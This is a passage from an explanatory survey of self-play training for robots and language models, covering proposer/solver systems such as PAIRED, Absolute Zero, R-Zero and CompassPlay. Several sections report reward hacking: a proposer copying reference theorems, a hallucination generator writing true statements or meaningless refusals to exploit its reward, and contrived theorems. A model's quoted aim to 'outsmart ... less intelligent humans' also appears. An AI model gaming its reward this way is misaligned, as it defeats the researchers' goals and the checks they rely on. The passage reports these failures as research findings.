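Alice is an unusual demonstrator because it has no particular skill early in training. It may knock a block across the table by accident, and this counts as a successful demonstration of moving the block to where it stopped. Alice's recordings can't fail the way human recordings of toppled towers did, because the goal is whatever Alice did. This may also explain how the arm overcomes the problem that the stacking arm could not overcome with its sparse reward. Bob must lift a block to one exact place to earn anything, whereas Alice only has to lift a block somewhere. If Bob then fails, Alice earns 5 points, which gives it a reason to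 lift blocks more often.

Some of Alice's routes are clumsy and could harm Bob's learning if Bob already has a better way to reach the goal, so Bob imitates Alice only on goals that Bob has failed to reach. When the researchers let Bob learn from all the recordings, its progress at flipping blocks became noticeably less stable. They also limited how far Bob's policy could move towards Alice's actions in a single update. Once the new policy makes one of those actions 1.2 times as probable as the old policy did, making it more probable doesn't improve the training objective any further. Without this limit, Bob was slightly slower to learn to pick up and stack blocks.

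Bob failed every test task when the researchers removed imitation altogether, so competition between Alice and Bob was not enough by itself. The method still needed demonstrations, but a person didn't have to provide them.

### Tasks that Bob had not practiced

The test tasks with one or two blocks were pushing them to a target, turning the correct side up, lifting one, and stacking them. Bob learned all four, although none was a separate task in training.

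For comparison, the researchers trained other agents directly on a mixture of the four tasks. One agent had no curriculum and made no progress. A second started with targets close to the blocks, and the targets gradually moved farther away while the required orientation became stricter. It learned to push and flip a single block. A third was set to practice lifting and stacking more often as it improved, but it learned nothing. The last agent combined these curricula and still couldn't pick up or stack blocks. Plappert and colleagues say they spent a decent amount of time trying to improve the curricula.

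Bob had demonstrations and the agents with handmade curricula didn't, so the comparison may not show that Alice designs better curricula than people do. The demonstrations could account for much of the difference, since Bob learned none of the tasks without them. A fairer test would give the other agents demonstrations too, since human demonstrations had already helped Nair and colleagues' arm learn to stack blocks from a sparse reward.

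In a larger experiment, Bob trained with up to ten objects from a library of 3D models, and used cameras as well as exact positions. This took 256 GPUs for each of the two policies and about 16,700 CPUs for the simulation. The test tasks included setting a table, placing chess pieces next to a board, standing dominoes in a curve and solving a tangram puzzle, all with objects that Bob had never handled. Plappert and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task and call the results decent for many of them. Bob had trouble with rolling balls, with curved pieces that fit together into a rainbow, and with stacking more than three blocks in the right order.

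Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) give exact success rates for a smaller version of the method in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*. Their Bob learned to move a 5 cm cube to within 5 cm of a target, and they then tested it without further training on six variations of the task. They also tried a design in which Bob's network consists of four simple behaviors and a part that blends them. After self-play, the behaviors stay fixed and a new blending part trains on each task with a sparse reward. The last column of the table gives results for agents trained from scratch on each task with hindsight experience replay, in which an agent that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if the cube's final position had been the goal.

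| Change to the task | Self-play alone | Self-play, then training on the task | No self-play, better of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger work area | 94% | 83% | 85% |
| Target always in the air | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Ball instead of a cube | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Target inside a box | 27% | 98% | 36% |
| Wall between cube and target | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Gripper locked shut, so the robot has to push | 2% | 52% | 92% |

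Bob handled new targets and a new shape well, but almost completely failed when there was a wall in the way or when grasping was impossible. His failure with the wall isn't surprising, since Alice never had to work around one. Self-play was still a useful starting point for learning that task. Further training after self-play succeeded 98% of the time, while training from scratch achieved nothing. With the gripper locked, however, Bob's habit of grasping made learning harder, and agents trained without self-play did much better.

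Jansonnie and colleagues also moved two of the trained policies to a real robot arm. The arm succeeded in 83% of 103 trials with the larger work area, the same rate as in simulation. With the wall, its success rate fell to 59% in 36 trials. The reward did not account for safety, so the researchers had to stop the gripper from pressing against the table, and they made the wall out of cardboard in case the robot hit it, which it sometimes did.

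### What people still had to supply

No one told Alice to lift several blocks at once, or to build a tower and steady it with part of the arm, though it did both. But people had supplied several things that made this possible:

- a simulator that could return to any starting arrangement
- a measure of the distance between an arrangement and a goal, with limits for what counted as close enough
- the bonus for valid goals, the penalty for objects outside the allowed area and the rule that ended an episode after an invalid goal
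- the objects, the table and the range of starting arrangements

The reset would be the hardest part to provide outside a simulator. After each of Alice's turns, someone would have to put every object back within a few centimeters of its original position or give Bob a second, identical table. The reverse version avoids this because Bob puts the objects back, but it works only if Bob can undo what Alice has done. Bob could not repair a glass that Alice broke, for example. Hills are also a problem because returning to the top is much harder than coasting down, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for the car in the valley. Plappert and colleagues planned to keep self-play in simulation and move only the trained Bob to a physical robot.

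The distance measure also limits what people can ask for. Someone who wants Bob to set a table has to give the exact position of every fork, which is less work than designing a reward. But a goal of this kind describes only where things end up, so people can't use it to ask Bob to move gently, keep away from someone's hand or wipe the table.

### When the goal-setter asks for the impossible

In the repeat version, every goal is possible because Alice has just reached it, but Alice can set only tasks that it can do in the world as it is. An agent that designs the world itself, for example by placing the walls of a maze, has more freedom, but it can also make the maze impossible to solve by walling off the exit. If its reward is the other agent's failure, walling off the exit is its best strategy, and the other agent learns nothing.

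Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a remedy called PAIRED. It adds a second solver. The agent that the researchers want to train is called the protagonist, and the second solver is the antagonist. Both attempt every maze, and the designer's reward is the difference between their returns:

regret = return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist

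Regret normally means the difference between the best return an agent could have achieved and the return it did achieve. Nobody knows the best possible return in a new maze, so the method uses the antagonist's return instead. In practice, both agents try each maze several times, and the designer's reward is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.

Suppose that reaching the exit earns 1 minus 0.005 for each step, failing earns 0, and every attempt ends after 80 steps.

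| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both solve it in 10 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 20 steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 60 steps | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The designer now gets no reward for an impossible maze. As with Alice, the highest reward comes from the easiest task that the learner can't yet do. The antagonist's reward is the same difference that the designer receives, so training pushes it to stay ahead of the protagonist.

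Dennis and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the designer together respond as well as they can, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest possible regret. In the maze example, a successful attempt earns between 0.6 and 1, so the protagonist's regret is at most 0.4 if it reaches the exit, however slowly, and at least 0.6 if it fails in a solvable maze. If some policy can solve every solvable maze, a protagonist that minimizes its largest regret must therefore solve them all. This conclusion requires the rewards for success and failure to be this clearly separated, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

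In the experiments, the designer placed the start, the exit and the blocks on a grid, and the protagonist could see only a small area in front of it. The researchers then tested the protagonist on mazes that people had drawn. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents.

| Who placed the blocks in training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
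| A designer rewarded for the agent's failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, but its agents still failed most of the time. In another experiment, the designer could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited the designer's strength at first and gradually removed the limit over 300 rounds of training. The designer that was rewarded for the robot's failure then made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero. With PAIRED, the task remained possible without anyone adjusting the designer's strength.

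Even with a second solver, the designer's reward doesn't distinguish impossible mazes from very hard ones, because it is zero whenever neither solver can get through. Companies that buy tasks for language models have the same difficulty when a model never succeeds at a task.

### Cheaper ways to choose a task

Another way to filter out impossible tasks is to measure how often the learner succeeds. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) trained a network to propose goals that the agent reached between 10% and 90% of the time. They compared it with asymmetric self-play on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any point in an open area or a U-shaped maze. Self-play did better than choosing points at random, but the agent learned faster with the network's goals. This was despite the comparison favoring self-play by leaving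 out Alice's practice, which took as many attempts as Bob's.

The network only had to output two coordinates, while Alice had to learn to walk to each goal before setting it. But the network could set goals that the robot couldn't reach, and it provided no demonstrations. Someone also had to define a goal as a pair of coordinates. That is an obvious choice for a robot that only has to walk somewhere, but a list of coordinates is a less natural way to describe useful arrangements of ten objects.

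Learned designers such as PAIRED's have also usually done worse than simpler methods that generate mazes at random, keep those with high scores and reuse them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. A designer may place dozens of blocks before receiving a single score, which makes it hard to work out which blocks affected the score. It also tends to produce mazes that are too similar.

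Random generation becomes less useful as mazes grow, because interesting ones become rarer. For example, few random mazes have a locked door that blocks the way to the exit. Mead and colleagues therefore let the designer build each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, and score it along the way. Combined with a new estimate of regret, this matched or beat reusing random mazes in small environments and did much better in large ones. The new estimate could give high scores to impossible mazes, so the researchers set the score to zero for any maze the agent had never solved.

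### Fourteen curricula for five walking robots

A legged robot is much more complex than a grid maze. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, training each combination of method and robot five times. Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, described each terrain.

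One of the 14 was a handmade curriculum of a kind standard for walking robots, which arranges terrain in rows of increasing difficulty. A group of robots moves up a row when at least half of them succeed, and down a row when they cover less than half the distance they should. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty.

| Robot | Random terrain | Only easy terrain | Handmade curriculum | PAIRED |
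|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 90.2% | 87.7% | 81.7% |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 28.9% |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 33.2% | 34.1% | 11.3% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 23.0% |
| Spot | 14.9% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.6% |

PAIRED did worse than random terrain on three of the five robots, although its second solver doubled the amount of simulation. On structured terrain that none of the methods had used in training, such as regular stairs and trenches, PAIRED beat random terrain on three robots, but the handmade curriculum did better than PAIRED on every robot except Spot.

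Gilewicz and colleagues tested four sets of terrain on each robot, for 20 combinations. The handmade curriculum was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 combinations, more than any other method. Training only on easy terrain also did well on gentle random terrain, which suggests that much of a curriculum's benefit there comes from not starting with terrain that is too hard.

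Handmade curricula worked here but failed in OpenAI's experiments because the two problems are different. A person can make terrain easier by lowering the stairs and narrowing the gaps, and a robot that can climb low stairs has begun to learn how to climb high ones. Moving a target closer to a block, however, doesn't teach a robot to grasp the block. An agent that sets goals seems most useful where people can't easily arrange tasks from easy to hard, and where its own attempts can serve as demonstrations.

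### An Alice that reads Bob's program

Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the names Alice and Bob for RALLY, the system they describe in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*. Both agents use a language model, and neither trains by reinforcement learning. Bob writes a program that controls a robot arm and revises it after failures. Alice reads the program, looks for weaknesses, and builds a simulated scene or a related task to expose them. If the program locates the objects only once, at the start, Alice might move one of them partway through.

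When Alice varies the scene of a single task, its score is

U = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s₁ − s₀)

where s₀ is Bob's success rate before revising the program and s₁ is the success rate two rounds later. A scene in which Bob improves from 20% to 80% scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A scene that Bob never learns to handle scores 0, and so does one that was never a problem. Alice earns nothing for a failure unless Bob then learns from it, which deals with impossible tasks without a second solver. Bob keeps a new version of the program only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any of the earlier ones.

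In its other role, Alice proposes related tasks for the same program, such as picking up a different object. Yoo and colleagues tested this with four systems for writing robot programs. With one, ASPIRE, Bob's program succeeded in about 70% of attempts at tasks it had not practiced, compared with 28% when the practice tasks were random. On a real arm, programs developed only in simulation succeeded in 74 of 80 attempts at four new tasks, such as putting a strawberry in a box. Without Alice, the program failed all 80, but it had been written for just one task. The comparison with random practice tasks is therefore better evidence of Alice's contribution.

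Much of Alice's contribution came from reading Bob's program. In a test on 12 tasks, varying the scenes at random didn't make the program more reliable. An Alice that saw only records of what the program had done raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and one that could also read the program raised it by 14.8 points. This advantage depends on Bob's policy being a readable program, so it would not carry over directly to a neural network such as the one in OpenAI's experiments.

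People still wrote the guidelines for Alice's proposals and the functions for building scenes, and the simulator limited which objects Alice could use. Alice and Bob also relied on ready-made tools for recognizing objects and moving the arm, which RALLY doesn't improve. If one of those tools gives the wrong position for an object and nobody notices, Alice may look for the mistake in Bob's program instead of in the tool.

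## Language models that write and solve their own problems

In RALLY, Alice and Bob used a language model without training it. Other researchers use a similar division of roles to train the model. A proposer writes a problem, a solver tries it several times, a checker scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates both the proposer and the solver. If the proposer's problems are good enough, a lab no longer has to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars per problem.

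### One round of training

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plays both roles and the checker is a Python interpreter, which runs code. Each problem is based on a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list gives 5 for the input [3, 8, 5]. The system can turn this into three kinds of problem:

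- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that gives the output. Here [5, 9] would also be correct.
- Write the program, given a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

A round of training has five steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For the third kind of problem, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
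2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use packages from a list of risky ones, or give different results when run twice.
3. As solver, the model tries the problem several times.
4. Python checks each attempt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and one in the wrong format −1.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, and training updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

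The proposer doesn't have to know the answer to its own problem, because Python computes it. The model can therefore set problems that it usually gets wrong and still receive reliable scores.

### Two rewards for the proposer

Zhao and colleagues want problems that are difficult but not impossible. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

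Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula. They train the proposer and the solver as two separate copies of the same model, and the problems are mathematics questions with no program to check the answers. The system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The table shows both rewards for eight attempts.

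| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward is highest for problems that the solver can barely solve, as Alice's was, whereas R-Zero's is highest when the solver gives its most common answer half the time. A "success" in R-Zero is only an answer that matches the most common one, so one success in eight means that all eight answers were different. This can happen because the question is hard or because it makes no sense.

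R-Zero also penalizes repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch resemble each other, the reward for each drops by 0.25. After training the proposer, R-Zero has it write 8,000 questions, collects ten answers to each, and trains the solver only on questions where three to seven of the answers agree.

### Results from 2025

Self-play can also use ordinary games, which need no proposer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a negotiation game, tic-tac-toe and a very small version of poker against themselves. They then tested the models on eight unrelated benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

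The next table compares scores before and after self-play with scores from another kind of training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each system used its own set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System and model | Before | After self-play | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6, from 57,000 curated mathematics problems |
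| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 49.0, from human-labeled problems |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.6 | 53.2, from human-labeled problems |
| SPIRAL, Qwen3 4B | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7, from imitating 25,000 games |
| SPIRAL, Qwen3 8B | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1, from imitating 25,000 games |

The comparison in the first row favors self-play because the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues also applied self-play to the general-purpose version, the starting point for the model trained on the 57,000 curated problems. It scored 46.8, 1.8 points below the model trained on those problems. On mathematics alone, their best 7B self-play model scored 39.1, while the best model trained on curated mathematics data scored 45.8. Larger models gained more from self-play, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points, compared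 with 4.5 from training on curated problems.

In R-Zero, training on self-written problems worked about as well as training on human-labeled ones, and using both worked better than either alone. Models that trained on their own problems first and human-labeled ones afterward scored 51.3 at 4B parameters and 56.8 at 8B.

SPIRAL compares self-play with imitating the 25,000 games, which a larger language model had played, and not with training on problems written by people. Its best evidence for self-play comes from varying the opponent. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games early on and 62.5% later, but its reasoning scores stopped rising. With self-play, the win rate stayed between 50% and 52% and the scores improved more. It is surprising that such simple games helped at all, but Liu and colleagues found that the models had learned habits,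 such as working through a problem case by case, that they used about as often in mathematics as in the games.

Models that had already been trained further after pretraining gained much less from the games. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning improved by 1.4. Much of the other models' larger gain may therefore have come from learning to use knowledge they already had.

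Training the proposer also mattered less than the theory of self-play would suggest. For two of the three models tested without it, most of the gain came from practicing on generated problems, not from the proposer learning to make them harder. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer and trained only the solver, the general-purpose 7B model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained proposer produced 3.5 of the 5.0 points gained by the 8B model, but only 2.4 of the 6.5 gained by the 4B model.

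### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues say their system uses "zero data", and Huang and colleagues also describe theirs as starting from zero. Both mean that nobody supplied problems and answers for this stage of training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and code, which gave them most of what they needed to write a sensible problem. In Absolute Zero, the version of Qwen with extra training on code started 3.6 points behind the general-purpose version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

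People also made the checker, chose the three kinds of problem, wrote the prompts for both roles, listed the risky packages and set the rewards. Absolute Zero began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, although the researchers say the model could have started without it. Researchers used human-written benchmarks to tell whether the training was working and, in R-Zero, when it had begun to make the model worse.

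People also still have to read what the models write. During self-play, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the work of preparing tasks but still needs human oversight.

### Repetitive and contrived problems

Training often stalls, although a proposer could in principle keep writing harder problems forever. The smallest R-Zero model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored highest after 15 steps of solver training. The 4B model improved until step 45, and then its score fell 2.5 points by step 60.

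One cause is repetition. Once a type of question earns a high reward, training pushes the proposer to generate more of it. Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points. Absolute Zero gives the proposer examples of earlier problems and requires it to write something different. Without these examples, the overall score fell by 3.0 points.

A model can also write problems that are new but contrived. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, most of them translated from school and university problems. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one for it to practice on.

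When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer came to write long, convoluted theorems. Late in training, more than 80% of them had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". Such theorems can be hard to prove and still teach the solver nothing useful for the original theorem.

The remedy was a third role, the Guide, which is another copy of the starting model and scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The system multiplies this score by a difficulty reward like Absolute Zero's, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in a batch also get zero. Suppose the Guide's score runs from 0 to 1. A contrived theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.75, but a Guide score of 0.2 reduces it to 0.15. A clear and relevant theorem that the solver proves half the time keeps its reward of 0.5 if the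 Guide gives it a 1.

With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of theorems proved and estimated that the method would eventually solve 7% more than their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning. They regard differences below 1.1% as too small to trust, so the 7% difference is probably real.

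They also report that their 7B model proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family. That comparison is much less even, because the large model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the small one had eight per round for 200 rounds, or 1,600 in total, and trained on its successes. The result shows that a small model can make up for its size with a lot of practice on a fixed set of problems, but not that this one became better than the larger model at mathematics in general.

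The Guide also took human work. The researchers did a long test run, read the theorems it produced, and revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. People design reward functions by similar trial and error. The researchers also used 2,048 examples from a stronger OpenAI model to teach the Guide to answer in the right format.

### Hard problems that teach the wrong thing

A clear, original problem of the right difficulty may still not help the model learn what the researchers want it to learn. Absolute Zero gives the same reward for a puzzle about dates as for one about geometry if the solver succeeds half the time on each, even if the goal is to improve at geometry.

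*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how useful each problem would be. For any problem with a known solution, it is possible to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter so that the model becomes more likely to produce that solution. CompassPlay compares the gradient g of a new problem with the average gradient r of some reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

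cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (‖g‖ × ‖r‖)

For a model with two parameters and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a problem with gradient (4, 3) has a reward of 4/5 = 0.8, because training on it mostly moves the model in the desired direction. A problem with gradient (0, 5) has a reward of 0. Both gradients have length 5, so the rewards differ only because the gradients point in different directions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on programming problems it wrote itself, as in Absolute Zero, but used 32 mathematics problems with human solutions as the reference. The model never saw these problems when writing its own, and it never trained on solving them.

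| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver's reward | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Agreement with the reference gradient | 58.4 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty was no better than not rewarding it. Rewarding it for agreement with the reference added 2.7 points, but this gain is uncertain because the average score varied by about as much between the three training runs. The gain in coding was smaller, at 1.5 points, but more consistent. If the result holds, 32 human-written problems can improve the direction of training.

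A proposer can also exploit a reward for usefulness. In a test on Bailey and colleagues' theorems, CompassPlay used one of the solver's proofs as the reference and showed the proposer the corresponding theorem. The proposer learned to copy that theorem, often just renaming its parts. After 75 rounds, 96% of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording, so a copy with 95% overlap and a cosine of 0.9 earns only 0.045. With this change, CompassPlay took 40% less computing time to prove as many theorems as the solver trained with the difficulty reward had proved after 150 rounds, but the researchers ran each method only once.

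*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar objection to R-Zero's reward. When a model is learning to use tools to examine images, the solver's uncertainty doesn't show whether a tool would help.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Another problem with R-Zero is that it has no independent source of correct answers. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers to a question are 12, because of a common misunderstanding, and the other four are 15, which is correct. R-Zero treats 12 as correct because it is the most common answer. The question passes the filter and earns the proposer a reward of 1 − 2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.8. Training then rewards the solver for answering 12 but not 15, so the mistake becomes more common.

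Huang and colleagues measured how often this kind of label was correct, using GPT-4o's answers as the standard. The share of correct majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The votes became less reliable as the proposer wrote harder questions, as it was meant to. A fixed version of the solver got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the last.

Filtering helps because a question with very little agreement is often ambiguous or has an unreliable answer. Without the filter, the 4B model scored 1.7 points lower in mathematics and 4.5 points lower on tests of general reasoning. But a filter based on agreement cannot remove a mistake that the solver makes most of the time.

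*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which different versions of the solver disagree. This could expose mistakes that only some versions make. The reward changes which questions the proposer asks, but the labels still come from a majority vote, and versions of one model are likely to share many mistakes.

In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer bases its problems on a large collection of documents, and the solver has to answer without seeing them. The correct answer comes from the documents instead of a vote, and the proposer can ask about things the model doesn't already know. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents. The method still depends on documents that people wrote, but they wrote them for other purposes, and nobody has to turn them into tasks.

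### Solvers that stop exploring

Training can also fail because of the solver. In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of each game, and one side may have an advantage. If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 points per game, the second averages −0.4, and the average over both is 0. Comparing wins to that shared average overstates how well the first player played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate average for each side of each game, so a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second.

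Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps. The text it wrote before each move shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the model kept reasoning, and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

Bailey and colleagues found a related problem: a common training method made their solver's attempts too similar. If the solver always writes the same proof of a theorem, it succeeds every time or fails every time, and the proposer gets no reward either way. They switched to a method that trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proves at most half the time.

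### Writing a whole environment

Most proposers write a question with a single answer, but many useful tasks take several steps. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write complete environments as Python programs. In a word-guessing game, for example, the program picks a secret word, accepts guesses, reports which letters are right, and gives a reward of 1 if the player finds the word within six tries. The model writes both the task and its reward function, then learns by playing the game itself.

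As proposer, the model also writes a hint for each environment. Its reward is

average return with the hint − average return without it

If the solver succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the proposer earns 0.5. The proposer earns nothing for a game that the solver always wins or can't win even with the hint. The hint serves the same purpose as the second solver in PAIRED, the maze-building method, but doesn't require training another agent. The formula could still reward a bad game, such as guessing a random number that the hint reveals, so the quality of the hints matters.

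On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. The researchers also trained models to use software tools, and the 30B model gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of tool use. These tests resemble the work that labs buy environments for more closely than tic-tac-toe does.

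Liu and colleagues found it critical to base the environments on documents from a pretraining corpus and to give the proposer a record of its earlier environments. Both supply material or variety that the model did not reliably produce by itself. People also had to design checks on the generated programs and safeguards against reward hacking, but they could reuse these for every environment.

### Practicing for a problem that nobody can check

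*Test-Time Self-Play: Scaling without a Verifier* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prepare a model for one difficult programming problem when no test is available to show whether its solution is right. The proposer reads the problem and writes easier ones that might help, and the model trains on those before trying the original.

In one example, the target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any K numbers in the list that include it. With the list 6, 9, 12 and K = 2, the answer for 9 is 3, the largest number that divides both 9 and another number in the list. The proposer first wrote a problem about finding the largest number that divides at least K numbers in the list. Another problem was to count how many numbers each divisor divides. A third combined these ideas and was almost the same as the target.

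For each practice problem, the proposer first writes a working program and then a matching description. The system runs the program on test inputs to get the correct outputs, so Python still checks the practice problems and only the target has no checker.

The researchers tested Qwen3 8B on programming problems from a public benchmark, published after the model's training data ended. Without any checker for the target problems, self-play raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. It also did better than the other methods tested, however strong the checker was. But the researchers had chosen problems that the model already solved sometimes, though less than 70% of the time. Self-play didn't help on problems the model had almost never solved beforehand. The method seems to make rare successes common, but it hasn't yet been shown to work on problems the model never solves.

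### Learning to detect false statements

Ordinary text can't be run like code to check whether it is true. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find statements that a given document doesn't support (hallucinations). A generator writes such statements and earns more when the detector misses them more often, but it earns nothing if the detector never catches them. For example, a statement caught in three of ten attempts earns a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

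The generator soon learned to exploit the reward by writing true statements. If the detector wrongly flags a true statement in one of ten attempts, the generator receives a reward of 0.9, more than it receives for the real hallucination. The detector then trains on a true statement labeled as false.

The researchers responded by rewarding a statement only if it passed at least one of two checks. A statement passes the first if it leaves out the correct answer, which comes from an existing set of questions and answers. It passes the second if it mentions a name or other specific item that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator then learned to refuse to answer or to write something meaningless, since such replies also leave out the correct answer. The researchers added a penalty of −1 for these replies.

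Yang and colleagues report that a small model trained this way matched or outperformed much more advanced ones at detecting hallucinations. But the detector had first learned from hand-labeled statements, and the checks relied on known answers. The experiment shows that self-play can get more use out of a limited supply of human labels. It also ran into the same problem as people who write reward functions, because each rule left a loophole that the next one had to close.

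A more general approach is to have another model judge the answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and the solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended text. A judge can score work that has no single right answer, but one that comes from the same model as the solver may share the solver's mistakes. Huang and colleagues consider creative writing and dialogue difficult for R-Zero because a majority vote means little when many answers are good.

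### Beyond mathematics and code

Several systems apply self-play to other subjects, usually by finding something that a program can check. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a model to turn practical decisions into equations, such as how many cakes and loaves a bakery should make with 40 hours of oven time. The proposer writes a word problem, the equations and a program to solve them. The solver receives only the word problem, and existing optimization software computes the correct answer from the proposer's equations.

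This system matched the best earlier methods, which used between 10,000 and 200,000 training examples. One of those methods relied on 8 human experts and another on 12. However, the software can't check whether the equations fit the story. If the bakery has 40 hours in the story but 50 in the equations, a solver that reads the story correctly gets the wrong score.

Jiang and colleagues also put a lot of work into designing the rewards. The proposer's reward combines five measures of a problem's structure, such as how many constraints it has and how they are connected. The solver earns partial credit of 0.05 to 0.20 for equations that fail checking, depending on the stage at which they fail. A simpler reward for the proposer gave worse results. Nobody had to write thousands of problems, but experts in optimization still had to describe what makes a problem useful.

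*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong models trained on prepared questions and answers. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about images. Its proposer describes a picture, and a third role writes a program that draws it, so the training needs no photographs. *MM-Zero* reports improvements on a wide range of image tests, even though drawings made by code are much simpler than most photographs.

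These results support part of the claim that self-play can replace human task-writing. When a program can calculate the answers, a model can now write thousands of useful practice problems, and training on them sometimes works as well as training on problems that people prepared. SPADE extends this to multi-step tasks and tool use. People then mainly need to build the checker and the proposer's rules, which can serve a whole subject instead of a single task.

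The evidence is much weaker for work that depends on expert judgment. The hallucination detector needed human labels to start with, and the search and image systems don't address tasks such as giving medical advice, where physicians write the rubrics. R-Zero's mathematics questions raised its 4B model's average on general reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2, but those tests also have fixed answers that people wrote, so the gain doesn't show that the method works for tasks that need expert judgment. To show that a proposer can replace the physicians, researchers would have to train one model on its own medical questions and another on the physicians' rubrics, then have doctors compare the advice without knowing which model gave it.

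## Self-play in driving, robot soccer and work with people

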